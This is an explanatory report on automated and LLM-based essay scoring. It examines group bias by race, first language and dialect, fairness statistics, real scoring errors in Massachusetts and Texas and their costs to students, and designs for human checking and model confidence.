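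An engine's scores can be right on average for a group but erratic for its members, so boards also compare agreement by group. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* recommends accuracy that is high enough in every group and similar across groups, with no group scored systematically too high or too low. QWK is a poor measure for this comparison because it falls when a group's scores span a narrow range. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a fine-tuned open model, Gemma 3, to score 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. QWK was 0.53 for German speakers and 0.71 for Turkish speakers, but the model put 77 per cent of the German speakers' essays and 80 per cent of the Turkish speakers' essays in the right band. Nearly all the German speakers' essays were in the top two of three bands, which lowered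 their QWK.

Differential item functioning means that equally able people from different groups score differently on the same task. A board looks for it by comparing the essay scores of candidates who did equally well on another measure, such as a multiple-choice section. Suppose group B's machine scores are 0.3 lower than those of matched candidates in group A. The case file may be causing the gap, for instance by requiring knowledge that group B is less likely to have. If human scores of the same essays show a gap of only 0.1, the engine has added the other 0.2. This method works only if the multiple-choice section is fair to both groups.

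### Why equal human scores can mislead

Many studies instead take essays with the same human score and check whether the machine scores differ by group. This seems to hold quality constant, but human scores contain error. On average, the true score behind a human score is

group average + reliability × (human score − group average)

Suppose reliability is 0.8, group A averages 4 and group B averages 3. Among essays that a rater gave a 3, group A's have an average true score of 4 + 0.8 × (3 − 4) = 3.2, and group B's have 3.0. More of group A's essays got a 3 through a rater's bad luck. An engine that gave every essay its true score would therefore seem to favour group A by 0.2. In general, a perfect scorer produces a gap of

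(1 − reliability) × difference between the group averages

A board should subtract this amount before it calls the rest bias.

### Race

In a June 2024 draft that The Hechinger Report obtained, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. They gave it the rubric but no scored examples. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the human raters' averaged 3.7. GPT-4o scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, but it scored Asian Americans 1.1 points lower, with an average of 3.2 instead of 4.3. Johnson and Zhang thought this extra penalty was unfair and too large to ignore, but they could not explain it.

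Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4o rarely gave high scores to anyone. It awarded three 6s, compared with 732 from the human raters. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the sample. Their average was 0.6 points above the overall average in the human scores, but only 0.4 points above it in GPT-4o's. A scorer that shrank all differences in human scores to two-thirds of their size, whoever wrote the essays, would produce the same result. Stretching the scale would then fix the problem, but it would not be enough if the penalty remained among equally good essays.

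Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, found little bias in the same model. They gave GPT-4o about 5,200 essays from another collection, along with a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received that score. For every racial group, the model's average was fairly close to the human average. The model's scores for Black students were 0.71 standard deviations below those for Asian and Pacific Islander students, but human raters also scored Black students lower than Asian and Pacific Islander students. Differences by sex, income and English-learner status were smaller.

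This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Burleigh and colleagues counted a difference as practically important only from 0.5 standard deviations. That is more than three times the limit of 0.15 for an SMD, so an engine could pass their test and fail a board's. GPT-4o also bunched its scores around 3 and 4 and gave no 6s. A model that gave every essay the same score would show no gap between groups, but Burleigh and colleagues acknowledge that strong writers from disadvantaged groups would lose the high scores they had earned.

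Another kind of experiment gives the model identical writing samples with different descriptions of the student. Warr did this with ChatGPT 3.5, and the scores changed with the student's race, social class and type of school (reviewed in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, 2025). A testing body can prevent this by leaving such details out of the prompt, but it cannot remove the clues to the student's background in the writing itself.

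### First language

ETS met this problem with e-rater, its automated essay scorer, long before generative models. According to The Hechinger Report, a study published in 2012 found that e-rater tended to give TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason is that some candidates had memorised well-structured paragraphs, and e-rater failed to detect when these were off topic, as human raters did.

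Gayed's model showed the opposite pattern. Among essays in the same human band, it scored German speakers 0.55 standard deviations above average and Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below. On a scale up to 5, writers with a European first language scored higher than writers with an East Asian one by 0.21 points in the bottom band, 0.33 in the middle and 0.30 in the top. Of the essays that human raters put in the bottom band, the model placed 52 per cent of the European group's in a higher band, compared with 34 per cent of the East Asian group's.

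Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be responding to habits of organisation or phrasing that the rubric does not cover, which would be bias. Or the European writers' essays may really be better than others in the same band, since each band covers several score points. The public data do not include the exact scores that would help test this.

A rough calculation suggests that the second explanation accounts for about half of the gap in the middle band. It assumes that true scores and rater errors are normally distributed, that each region's score distribution matches its share of essays in the three bands, and that the averaged human ratings have a reliability of 0.82, as they would with two raters who correlate at 0.70. Under these assumptions, a perfect scorer would put European writers about 0.16 points ahead in the middle band, partly because they cluster near its top and partly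 because of rater error. The remaining 0.17 points could be bias, and a board with access to the exact scores could check whether they are.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked whether a model that can recognise non-native writers also scores them worse. They gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American students on six topics, 561 of them by non-native speakers. The model predicted each writer's first-language background in one session and scored the essay in another. Its predictions were right about 82 per cent of the time, while always answering "native" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. The model beat that rule only on the topic with many non-native writers, where it was right 86 per cent of the time and the rule 75 per cent.

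When GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker, its scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it did not, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. Essays with many signs of a second language may be harder to score. Because the scoring was separate from the guessing, these results do not show that recognising a non-native writer caused the larger errors. Differences by gender were minimal.

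Huang and Wilson reported in October 2025 that a traditional scoring engine showed larger overall gaps for English learners, while LLMs showed subtler ones. A single standardized mean difference for the group is most likely to catch the larger overall gaps. To catch the subtler ones, a board has to compare scores at each level and allow for rater error.

### Dialect and informal writing

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gives the example "she fun", which has no form of "to be". A test of standard written English can legitimately count this as an error, but a test of history or reasoning about cases should not.

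*The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) describes an experiment in which Hofmann and colleagues gave five models the same content in African American and standard English and had them choose adjectives for the speaker. GPT-4 chose positive adjectives when the prompt named the speaker's race, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. Dialect also affects how accurately models answer questions. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), average accuracy fell by 15.5 per cent on social science questions and 18.2 per cent on humanities questions after the researchers converted the questions into African American English.

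Neither experiment involved scoring essays. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, came closer with informal and non-native English. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions and rewrote each one in three ways that were meant to leave the content unchanged. Two open models then scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with an explicit instruction to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English. For the 20 essay questions, the average penalties were these:

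| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalties in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero. The experiment isolates the effect of style better than comparing real groups would, but its essays were few and artificial. Rewriting an argument in slang may also weaken the argument, and the human scores applied to each question, not to each rewritten version.

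However, *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that, with an LLM-based scoring system, answers in short, simple words and sentences generally scored about as well as more sophisticated ones. Simple English is not a dialect, so a board would still have to test dialect separately. Speakers of the dialect should write the test essays, because research cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* found that human rewrites harmed models' reasoning considerably more than dialect features inserted by rule.

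### Where the bias comes from

A model may acquire bias from the text it first trained on. Morley and Walland explain that a model learning to predict words can use any association that improves its predictions, including the one between "he" and "doctor". Later training can teach the model to avoid open prejudice without removing the association, which would fit GPT-4's different reactions to a named race and to a dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that, in tasks on subjects such as healthcare and salaries, models responded to the form of a dialect itself and, in some cases, to the race they inferred from it.

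Human ratings are another source of bias for models fine-tuned on them. Having too few essays from a group could also bias scores, but this does not seem to explain Gayed's results. The fine-tuning set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers slightly high. It also scored Chinese speakers low, although they had the most essays, 83. However, Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that adding machine-written essays for under-represented racial groups could help reduce bias. A board can try this, but it needs essays by real members of the group to find out whether it worked.

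The prompt is the easiest source to investigate, because a board can change its wording and rescore the same essays. It might remove the word "sophisticated" from the rubric or replace sample essays that all come from native speakers. The board has to measure the effect of each change, because an instruction can fail, as one did in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment.

### Why small groups go untested

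If machine and human scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.75, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25) = 0.71, in units of the human standard deviation. The SMD for a group of n people then has a standard error of

0.71 / √n

On one of Yang and colleagues' topics, only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native speakers. With a group that small, the standard error is 0.14, and a board would miss a real shift of 0.25 more often than not. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.15, the board needs about 175 essays from the group. If the group makes up 2 per cent of candidates, a random sample would need almost 9,000 essays to include that many. Collecting extra essays from the group or combining several years of results is cheaper.

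Merging small groups into larger ones can hide unfair scoring. Gayed's model scored Hindi speakers 0.29 standard deviations above average and Korean speakers 0.34 below, so the two shifts would nearly cancel in a single "Asian" category. Testing many small groups separately can produce false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5 per cent significance level, a board should expect about one, so it should repeat a worrying result on new essays before acting on it.

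The data needed to compare groups often do not exist. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* sets out its three criteria but could not apply them by demographic group, because the essays came without that information. Even when data on disability exist, studies do not always use them. Yang and colleagues took their essays from a collection of 25,996 that records disability, according to *Cyborg Data* (2025), but they studied only gender and first language. Burleigh and colleagues did not report results by disability either. A single disability category would also combine dyslexia, which affects spelling, with conditions that affect how much a candidate can write in the time allowed.

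### When definitions of fairness conflict

Even with plenty of data, a scoring engine can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) explains that essay-scoring researchers compare the size and direction of errors across groups, while machine-learning researchers often check whether people who deserve a high score are equally likely to get one in every group.

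Suppose 80 of 100 candidates in group A deserve to pass and 40 of 100 in group B do. In both groups, the engine passes 90 per cent of those who deserve it and 10 per cent of those who do not:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving candidates who pass | 72 | 36 |
| Undeserving candidates who pass | 2 | 6 |
| Share of passes that are deserved | 97% | 86% |

Deserving candidates have the same chance of passing in both groups, so the engine is fair to them. But a pass is less reliable in group B, where one in seven passes is a mistake. If the board raised the pass mark for group B to correct this, more of that group's deserving candidates would fail. The engine could make a pass equally reliable in both groups by passing only 1 undeserving candidate in group B instead of 6. But undeserving candidates would then have a 10 per cent chance of passing in group A and less than 2 per cent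 in group B. As long as the groups differ in skill and some undeserving candidates pass, no engine can give both groups the same pass rate for deserving candidates, the same pass rate for undeserving candidates, and equally reliable passes.

Adding points to one group's scores could bring group B's SMD to zero, but identical essays would then get different scores depending on who wrote them. A board should choose its definition of fairness before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick whichever one the engine satisfies.

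### Could a machine be fairer than human raters?

An engine that scores every candidate can still be consistently unfair to a group of them. Supporters of machine scoring consider using one engine fairer than using human raters, who tire and differ in severity.

There is less evidence of group bias among trained examiners than this argument suggests. Morley and Walland review several British studies, from 1983 to 2002, that looked for bias by sex or ethnic origin in exam marking and found none large enough to affect grades. They attribute this to training, monitoring and anonymous scripts. The studies did not cover dialect or second-language writing, so they do not show that people would mark such writing better than machines.

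A machine's advantage over human raters is that a board can test it more thoroughly. The board can have 500 essays rewritten in another dialect, score both versions overnight and repeat the test after every change to the engine. Human raters could not read so many pairs without noticing the pattern. If the board finds a bias, it can correct one engine instead of retraining hundreds of people. But a bias it misses can affect the whole group of test takers.

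If raters underrate group B by 0.2 standard deviations and the engine does not, group B's SMD is +0.2, and the usual check flags the engine as too lenient. Having both score pairs of essays that differ only in dialect would show whether the raters or the engine is biased, provided that the pairings are hidden from both.

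## What happens to test takers when automated scores are wrong?

Two American states have recently corrected essay scores that came at least partly from machines. Massachusetts found about 1,400 wrong scores in 2025 after a technical fault, and Texas has raised thousands of scores after schools asked for a human to reread the essays. In both states, the corrections depended largely on someone complaining. Some Texas students learned weeks late that they had passed. These were school tests, so the harm from a wrong score on a test used for visas or professional licences has to be inferred from what those scores decide.

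### A zero for an essay worth six points

In July 2025 a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some essays did not match their preliminary scores on the state test, the MCAS. The teacher told the principal and district leaders. An assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, found that one score seemed to be wrong by one point and another by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6.

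Cognia, the state's testing contractor, then investigated and rescored the affected essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state said the error affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays and that it had resolved the problem by early August. Families usually get their reports in the autumn, so most would never have seen the wrong scores. The errors could not have kept anyone from graduating, because Massachusetts voters had removed the test from the graduation requirements in November 2024.

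The published figures are inconsistent. The state reportedly said that the fault affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten per district. Two affected students per district, each with two misscored essays, would account for only 580. The state may have meant the typical district, with most of the errors in a few large ones, or it may have meant one or two students per school. Boston.com gives no breakdown that would settle the question.

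### What went wrong in Massachusetts

The state described the cause only as a temporary technical issue. That could mean the engine misjudged the essays or never received them intact.

The AI scoring engine that news reports blamed was almost certainly not a prompted LLM. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2024) describes a system that learns from thousands of essays scored by people. Rhode Island licenses the Massachusetts tests for grades 3 to 8, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), prepared with Cognia, identifies the engine as a modern version of Project Essay Grade, Ellis Page's feature-based program. The engine now calculates about 850 properties of each essay. Massachusetts had the same tests and contractor that year, so it probably used the same engine, though this evidence is indirect.

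Rhode Island's engine had passed its validation. Its QWK with human scores on about 300 essays per question was between 0.79 and 0.94, usually close to the agreement between two people. But a good engine can still produce a wrong score if the software around it fails. Rhode Island's procedure sends an essay to a person if scoring times out or the system reports an error, but if the text field arrives empty, the system marks the essay as blank and nobody reads it. A fault that lost the text before it reached the engine could therefore give a good essay a zero. This might explain the worst score in Lowell, but not the errors of one and two points, which could be ordinary disagreement between scorers.

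Massachusetts had also tested automated scoring at length before adopting it. In 2018, after the official results were out, an engine rescored nearly 400,000 responses and met the state's criteria on almost all measures, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). Such a trial shows how well the engine scores essays, but it cannot reveal a fault that first occurs years later.

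The state had a check during live scoring, because people also scored 10 per cent of the essays. If these were a random sample, the roughly 75,000 essays people read would have included about 140 of the 1,400 affected ones. If the fault took three points off each affected essay, the average gap between machine and human scores would have changed by only 0.006 points. To find a fault like this, someone has to look into individual essays with large gaps.

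### The rescoring record in Texas

In Texas, a district or parent can ask for a person to rescore a written answer on the state test, STAAR. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 of the 2026 requests led to higher scores.

Requests for rescoring grew more than twentyfold in two years, but this does not mean that errors increased. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to superintendents and the media spreading the word that districts can request rescoring. The success rate also fell. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that about 28 per cent of that year's requests had led to a change by the end of July. In 2026 the figure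 was about 21 per cent. One would expect this decline if districts began with their strongest cases and later added weaker ones.

Texas's scoring engine differs from generative AI like ChatGPT because it is feature-based and generates no text. State officials give a different reason, that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next. But a model such as GPT-4 does not change its weights between essays either, and Texas did retrain its engine during the spring 2024 test, using new human scores, and then rescored every response.

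Neither state's record therefore measures how often a prompted LLM would be wrong. But a student who fails because of a wrong score faces the same consequences whichever kind of engine produced the score.

### Did people or the computer make more mistakes?

The computer had assigned 58 per cent of the scores that Texas raised in 2026, and people had assigned 42 per cent. People score only about a quarter of all responses, so the state raised their scores at roughly twice the rate of the computer's. This seems to show that people make mistakes more often than the computer does.

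But people do not get a typical quarter of the responses. The Texas Education Agency's figures for spring 2024 show why people scored the responses they did:

| Reason a person scored the response | Share of human-scored responses |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 34% |
| The engine had low confidence in its score | 58% |
| The response or its score looked unusual | 8% |

About two-thirds of the human-scored responses were therefore difficult or odd for the engine. Such responses are probably harder for people to score too, and a second reader is more likely to disagree with the first.

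A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Out of every 100 responses in spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72, while people scored about 9.5 from the random sample and 18.7 difficult ones. Suppose the state raises difficult responses 2.3 times as often as others, whoever scored them first. The human share of the raised scores would be

(9.5 + 2.3 × 18.7) / (72 + 9.5 + 2.3 × 18.7) = 42 per cent

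This matches the 2026 figure, although the calculation assumes that people and the engine are equally accurate on responses of equal difficulty.

The 42 per cent also depends on which scores districts challenged. Menchaca reports who first assigned the raised scores, but not who first assigned all 64,489 challenged scores. If people had also assigned 42 per cent of the challenged scores, human and machine scores would have been raised at the same rate. If people had assigned only 20 per cent, human scores would have been raised at a much higher rate than machine scores.

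The person who rescores a response is not always right either. A rescorer who shares the habits of other trained raters will tend to uphold human scores and change machine scores, even where the machine was more accurate. Chief Justice Scott Brister, ruling against districts that had sued over the scoring, noted that rescoring can show whether a person and the computer agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

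Some scores would rise on a second reading even if nobody had made a clear mistake. Suppose two equally good readers agree 60 per cent of the time, and the second is equally likely to score higher or lower when they differ. A second reading would then raise 20 per cent of scores, close to the 21 per cent in Texas. Districts choose responses they think deserve higher scores, which should push the figure up further.

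Texas could use data it already collects to find out whether the engine or human scorers make more errors. The engine and a person both score a random sample of responses, so experts could rescore a few thousand of those responses without knowing which scores came from the engine.

### Dallas and its third-graders

The Dallas school district sent 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 35 per cent came back with higher scores. The year before, it sent more than 4,600, and about 43 per cent came back higher. Texas counted 2,758 requests for the whole state in spring 2024, but the Dallas and state figures may count different things. The Dallas Morning News describes the 4,600 as answers, and one reading test contains several written answers. The state figure also covers only reading tests from the spring.

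Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring in 2025, 85 per cent received higher scores, and nearly 40 per cent gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted gained points. Ordinary disagreement between good human scorers would not produce results like these, even if districts had chosen the tests most likely to gain points.

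The scoring rules may partly explain the size of the gains. Under the spring 2024 rules, a reader gave an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. An essay with 0 for ideas automatically got 0 for conventions. The final score was either the sum of the scores from two readings or double an expert's score. If an essay first got 0 for ideas and an expert then gave it 1 for ideas and 1 for conventions, its total would rise from 0 to 4, even though the two scores for ideas differed by only one point.

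Automatic zeros are another possible cause. In spring 2024 the engine gave a zero, with no human reading, to any essay that had fewer than nine words or in which at least 80 per cent of the text matched the reading passage, the question or the directions. The first rule applied to 9.6 per cent of third-grade essays and the second to 5.4 per cent. In grade 7 each applied to about 3 per cent. An eight-word essay is very unlikely to gain 4 points from a human reader, but one that quotes a long passage and adds a few good sentences might. If this happened in Dallas, the cause was a threshold the state had approved, and the engine never judged the writing. However, the rules may have changed by 2025, and the Dallas figures don't show which essays received automatic zeros.

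### What a low score costs a student

The best-documented harm to individuals occurred at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas. The district sent tests from 59 of the school's students for rescoring in 2025, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven students who had failed their English test passed after rescoring. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English the next year. One could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, one had room in her schedule for another advanced class, and one got a simpler route to graduation.

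The new scores arrived weeks after school had ended, and until then these students believed they had failed. The principal, Ben Jones, had bought medals for students who met their goals, and he later learned that some who had earned one did not get it. The school reported these cases without saying whether a person or a computer had first scored each test, so some of the original scores may have come from people.

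A low STAAR score cannot make a student repeat a year, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026). But changing a score later does not make up for a year the student has already spent in an unnecessary remedial class.

Challenging a score in Texas also costs $50 per request unless the score rises. At that rate, the 65 per cent of Dallas's 2025 requests that did not change the score would have cost the district about $176,000.

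### Harm to schools and to teaching

Texas gives every school and district a rating from A to F that depends heavily on STAAR results, and low ratings can lead to closure or state intervention. Small changes in scores can change a rating. In September 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit for short typed answers after experts reviewed responses that the original rules had not anticipated, such as "ferst" for "first". The Texas Tribune reports that nine schools and five districts got better ratings as a result. One Galveston school rose six points to 75, up from a D, and the Southwest district rose from 79 to 80, which raised its grade to a B.

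This case shows that scoring errors in only 1.7 per cent of tests can put a school in the wrong category. The automated scoring engine had not scored any of these answers, but an essay engine that scored the same share of a school's students too low could have the same effect.

Corrected scores can also come too late to count in school ratings. In Arlington, Texas, a quarter of the students in grades 3 to 8 whose rescoring results had come back received higher scores. But a problem at the state agency kept the new results out of the published ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, and the district planned to appeal. This does not show that a scoring error closed a school or caused a state takeover. In Texas, a takeover can follow when one school has five failing ratings in a row, so a wrong rating would matter most in the fifth year.

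The harm to teaching is also inferred. Some Texas teachers get raises that depend partly on test results, so they have a reason to teach whatever raises the engine's scores. If longer answers score higher, teachers may have pupils practise writing longer answers when they should be practising how to support a claim. To document this, researchers would have to compare lessons before and after the change to machine scoring, or in places with and without it. Complaints that teachers "teach to the test" are not enough evidence, because people also made them about hand-scored tests.

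### Lost places, licences and visas

The Dallas students lost time and choices, but someone with a wrong score on an admission, licensing or language test could lose a university place, a job or the right to live in a country, because institutions use the scores to make these decisions. If a visa requires a certain score and the engine scores a qualified applicant below it, the applicant cannot meet the requirement until someone corrects the score or the applicant passes another test.

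Suppose 100,000 people take the social workers' licensing essay and 60 per cent of them deserve to pass. If a technical fault gave zeros at the Massachusetts error rate, one essay in 540, about 185 candidates would wrongly get a zero, and about 110 of them would fail when they should have passed.

Ordinary errors near the cut score are harder to notice than a fault that gives good essays zeros, because a candidate who gets a 3 instead of a 4 has no obvious reason to suspect a mistake. By the time anyone corrects the score, the candidate may have missed out on a university place or job.

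Wrong passes harm future clients instead, who would probably never learn that a scoring error was involved.

### Why complaints miss most errors

The share of scores that change cannot serve as an error rate for the Texas system, because that would assume every unchallenged response was scored correctly. Defenders of the system point out that the share is small. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, and that scores changed for less than 0.5 per cent of their written responses.

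If each request concerned one test, districts and parents challenged about 2 per cent of the tests. If all the unchallenged tests were scored correctly, about 13,300 scores in total would have needed raising. If unchallenged tests would have gained points as often as challenged ones, the total would be about 660,000. The true number is probably well below 660,000, since people challenge the scores that look most doubtful, but the complaints are not enough to place it within this range.

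Complaints mostly reveal scores that are too low, because a student who gets too many points has no reason to object. Texas also does not lower scores on review. If an engine scores too high as often as it scores too low, complaints can uncover at most half of its errors. Correcting only the low scores also raises the average in districts that complain, so two schools with the same scoring errors can end up with different ratings.

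Someone has to see both the answer and the score to notice that they don't match. The Lowell teacher saw both, but schools in Massachusetts did not receive every essay. Cognia's *Using Early Release Data Files* (2025) puts the share of essays released for grades 3 to 8 at about 50 per cent. People who take a licensing or language test on their own often see only a score, and they have no teacher to compare it with their usual work.

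People are also less likely to question a wrong score that fits their expectations. A zero for a pupil who has always struggled looks more plausible than a zero for a strong writer. If an engine scores second-language writers too low, teachers who expect low scores from them may not question the results. The errors that add to an existing disadvantage are then the least likely to prompt a complaint.

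Cost also discourages challenges. Most students at Thomas Jefferson come from low-income families, and Jones thought it unlikely that their parents would risk $50 on a second opinion. The Dallas district took that risk for them but limited its requests because of the fee, according to GovTech. Alpine, a district of about 900 students, sent in a sample of 79 tests, and roughly 37 per cent gained points. Parents are also less likely to challenge a score if they don't know they can, or if they can't easily write to the agency in English.

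Researchers were studying testing errors long before the current scoring engines. Education Week (2003) reported on a Boston College study that found one publicly reported testing error in 1976 and 14 in 1999. The increase could mean more mistakes, more tests or more people checking. The researchers warned that growing demands on testing companies and weak oversight would let more human errors go undetected.

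A testing body can find more errors by looking for them itself than by waiting for complaints. The review that gave 27,200 Texas students extra credit covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised about twice as many students' scores as that year's rescoring requests. It also helped students whose schools had never complained. The review and the requests covered different kinds of question, so these totals do not show which kind had more errors.

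Since December 2025, Texas has also automatically rescored essays by students whose total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). State law will require this from the 2027–28 school year, as the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains. The rule helps students who would not have complained, but it is aimed at small errors near a boundary. A student who is three points short because the engine deducted four points too many from an essay gets no automatic rescore and still depends on someone noticing the mistake.

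## Can human checking make up for weaker evidence?

Complaints uncover errors only after candidates have their results. A testing body can also have people read essays before it reports scores, as Texas does with about a quarter of its responses. This may appeal to a body with weak evidence, because a careful reader might catch the engine's errors. How well it works depends on which essays people read and whether they see the engine's score first.

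### A machine that checks human raters

In the most cautious design, only the human score counts. A rater scores the licensing essay while the engine scores it in the background. If the two scores differ by, say, two points or more, a second rater reads the essay. Tes (2024) reported that AQA, England's largest exam board, was planning a similar trial. AQA wanted to see how closely AI marks matched those of senior markers, and to use the comparison to find individual markers whose marking had become inaccurate.

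This design catches slips, such as a rater typing 1 instead of 4, and raters who grow harsher as the day goes on. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) recommends starting with it because raters never see the machine's score, which makes direct harm to students very unlikely. But it misses small errors and errors that the rater and the engine share. If a rater gives a 3 to an essay that deserves a 4, and the engine gives it a 4, the gap is too small to trigger a second reading and the candidate fails.

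The board needs less evidence for this design than for any other, because a poor engine mostly causes unnecessary second readings. The board still has to check for group bias. An engine that underrates second-language writers will flag more of their good scores as too high, and some of those scores will come down. Joanna Williamson therefore wants testing bodies to monitor whether discrepancies affect some groups more than others. It also helps if the second rater doesn't know either score.

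### Two scores for every essay

In the next design, which ACT uses, a person and the engine each score the essay, and both scores count. The testing body adds or averages them if they are close, and another person resolves larger differences. If the engine gave a good essay a zero, it would stand out immediately against the person's score.

One-point gaps are harder to resolve. If the rater gives a 4 and the engine a 3, the average is 3.5, and a rounding rule decides whether the candidate gets a licence. The board could instead call in another reader whenever the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut. If the scores correlate at 0.80 and the rater and engine each pass half the candidates, about 20 per cent of essays would need another reader.

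An average can be more accurate than either score because independent errors partly cancel out. Let V(h) be the variance of the rater's errors, V(m) the variance of the machine's, and b any uniform bias in the machine. If the errors are independent, the average has a mean squared error of

(V(h) + V(m) + b²) / 4

This is lower than the rater's own error, V(h), when

V(m) + b² < 3 V(h)

By the same reasoning, the average is more accurate than the machine alone when the rater's mean squared error is less than three times the machine's. If V(h) = 0.2, V(m) = 0.3 and neither is biased, the average has a mean squared error of 0.125, lower than either alone. If V(m) is 0.9 instead, the average's error is 0.275, higher than the rater's 0.2, so the board would do better to use the rater alone. Something like this probably happened on Praxis, where averaging a consistent rater's scores with GPT-4's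 made them worse.

A weighted average can avoid this. If the machine is unbiased and its errors are independent of the rater's, the best weight for its score is V(h) / (V(h) + V(m)), which is 0.18 in the bad case. The error then falls to 0.16, slightly lower than the rater's error alone.

Errors that the rater and the machine share do not cancel. In the earlier example of raters who are swayed by fluent prose and an engine that is swayed even more, combining scores gives these results:

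| | One rater | Two raters averaged | Rater and engine averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another rater | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

A board that looked only at agreement would choose the combination of rater and engine, which is the worst of the three options at measuring reasoning. So even when a person scores every essay, the board needs evidence about which qualities of an essay raise the engine's score. It also needs the usual checks for group bias and manipulation, because the engine supplies half the score.

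Casabianca and colleagues suggest that when there are no human ratings, using scores from several AI systems might cover more of the construct. This would help most if the systems made different mistakes. The three models in OpRaise's study agreed with each other much more than with human markers, so averaging their scores would probably leave their shared errors in place.

### Passing uncertain essays to people

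The large savings begin when people read only some of the essays. The engine scores every essay and estimates how likely each score is to be right. If that estimate is above a threshold, the score stands. Otherwise, a person scores the essay. The board then needs evidence that these estimates predict the engine's errors, as well as evidence about the scores themselves.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this on 2,100 yes-or-no judgements about whether students had shown a particular understanding in a conversation about mathematics. The majority view of three experts served as the correct answer. Three small models each gave a judgement and then the probability that it was right. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence does not help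 distinguish correct judgements from wrong ones.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Average stated confidence | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Gemini's confidence ratings were always close to certainty, but about one in ten of its judgements was wrong. It used only three different confidence values, so no threshold could separate its correct judgements from its wrong ones.

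Even the best of these results leaves many errors in place. Suppose confidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong judgements. If people took over the least confident fifth of judgements, they would see about 70 per cent of Haiku's errors and half of GPT-5.4 nano's. About 3 per cent of Haiku's remaining judgements would still be wrong. Burleigh passed uncertain cases to a larger model instead of to people, and essay scores are more complicated than yes-or-no judgements, so a board would have to repeat the test on its own essays.

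All three models were less confident on responses where the experts had disagreed, which suggests that their confidence reflects how hard the responses are to score. It also means that human checkers receive the responses that people score least consistently, so one extra human score may not be enough to establish the correct score.

Developers can estimate confidence in other ways, such as reading the probabilities a model gives to each possible score, but Burleigh notes that companies often withhold these probabilities. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternatives tested. When confidence is well calibrated, 80 per cent of the scores with a confidence of 0.8 are right. With every method, though, confidence clustered near the top of the scale.

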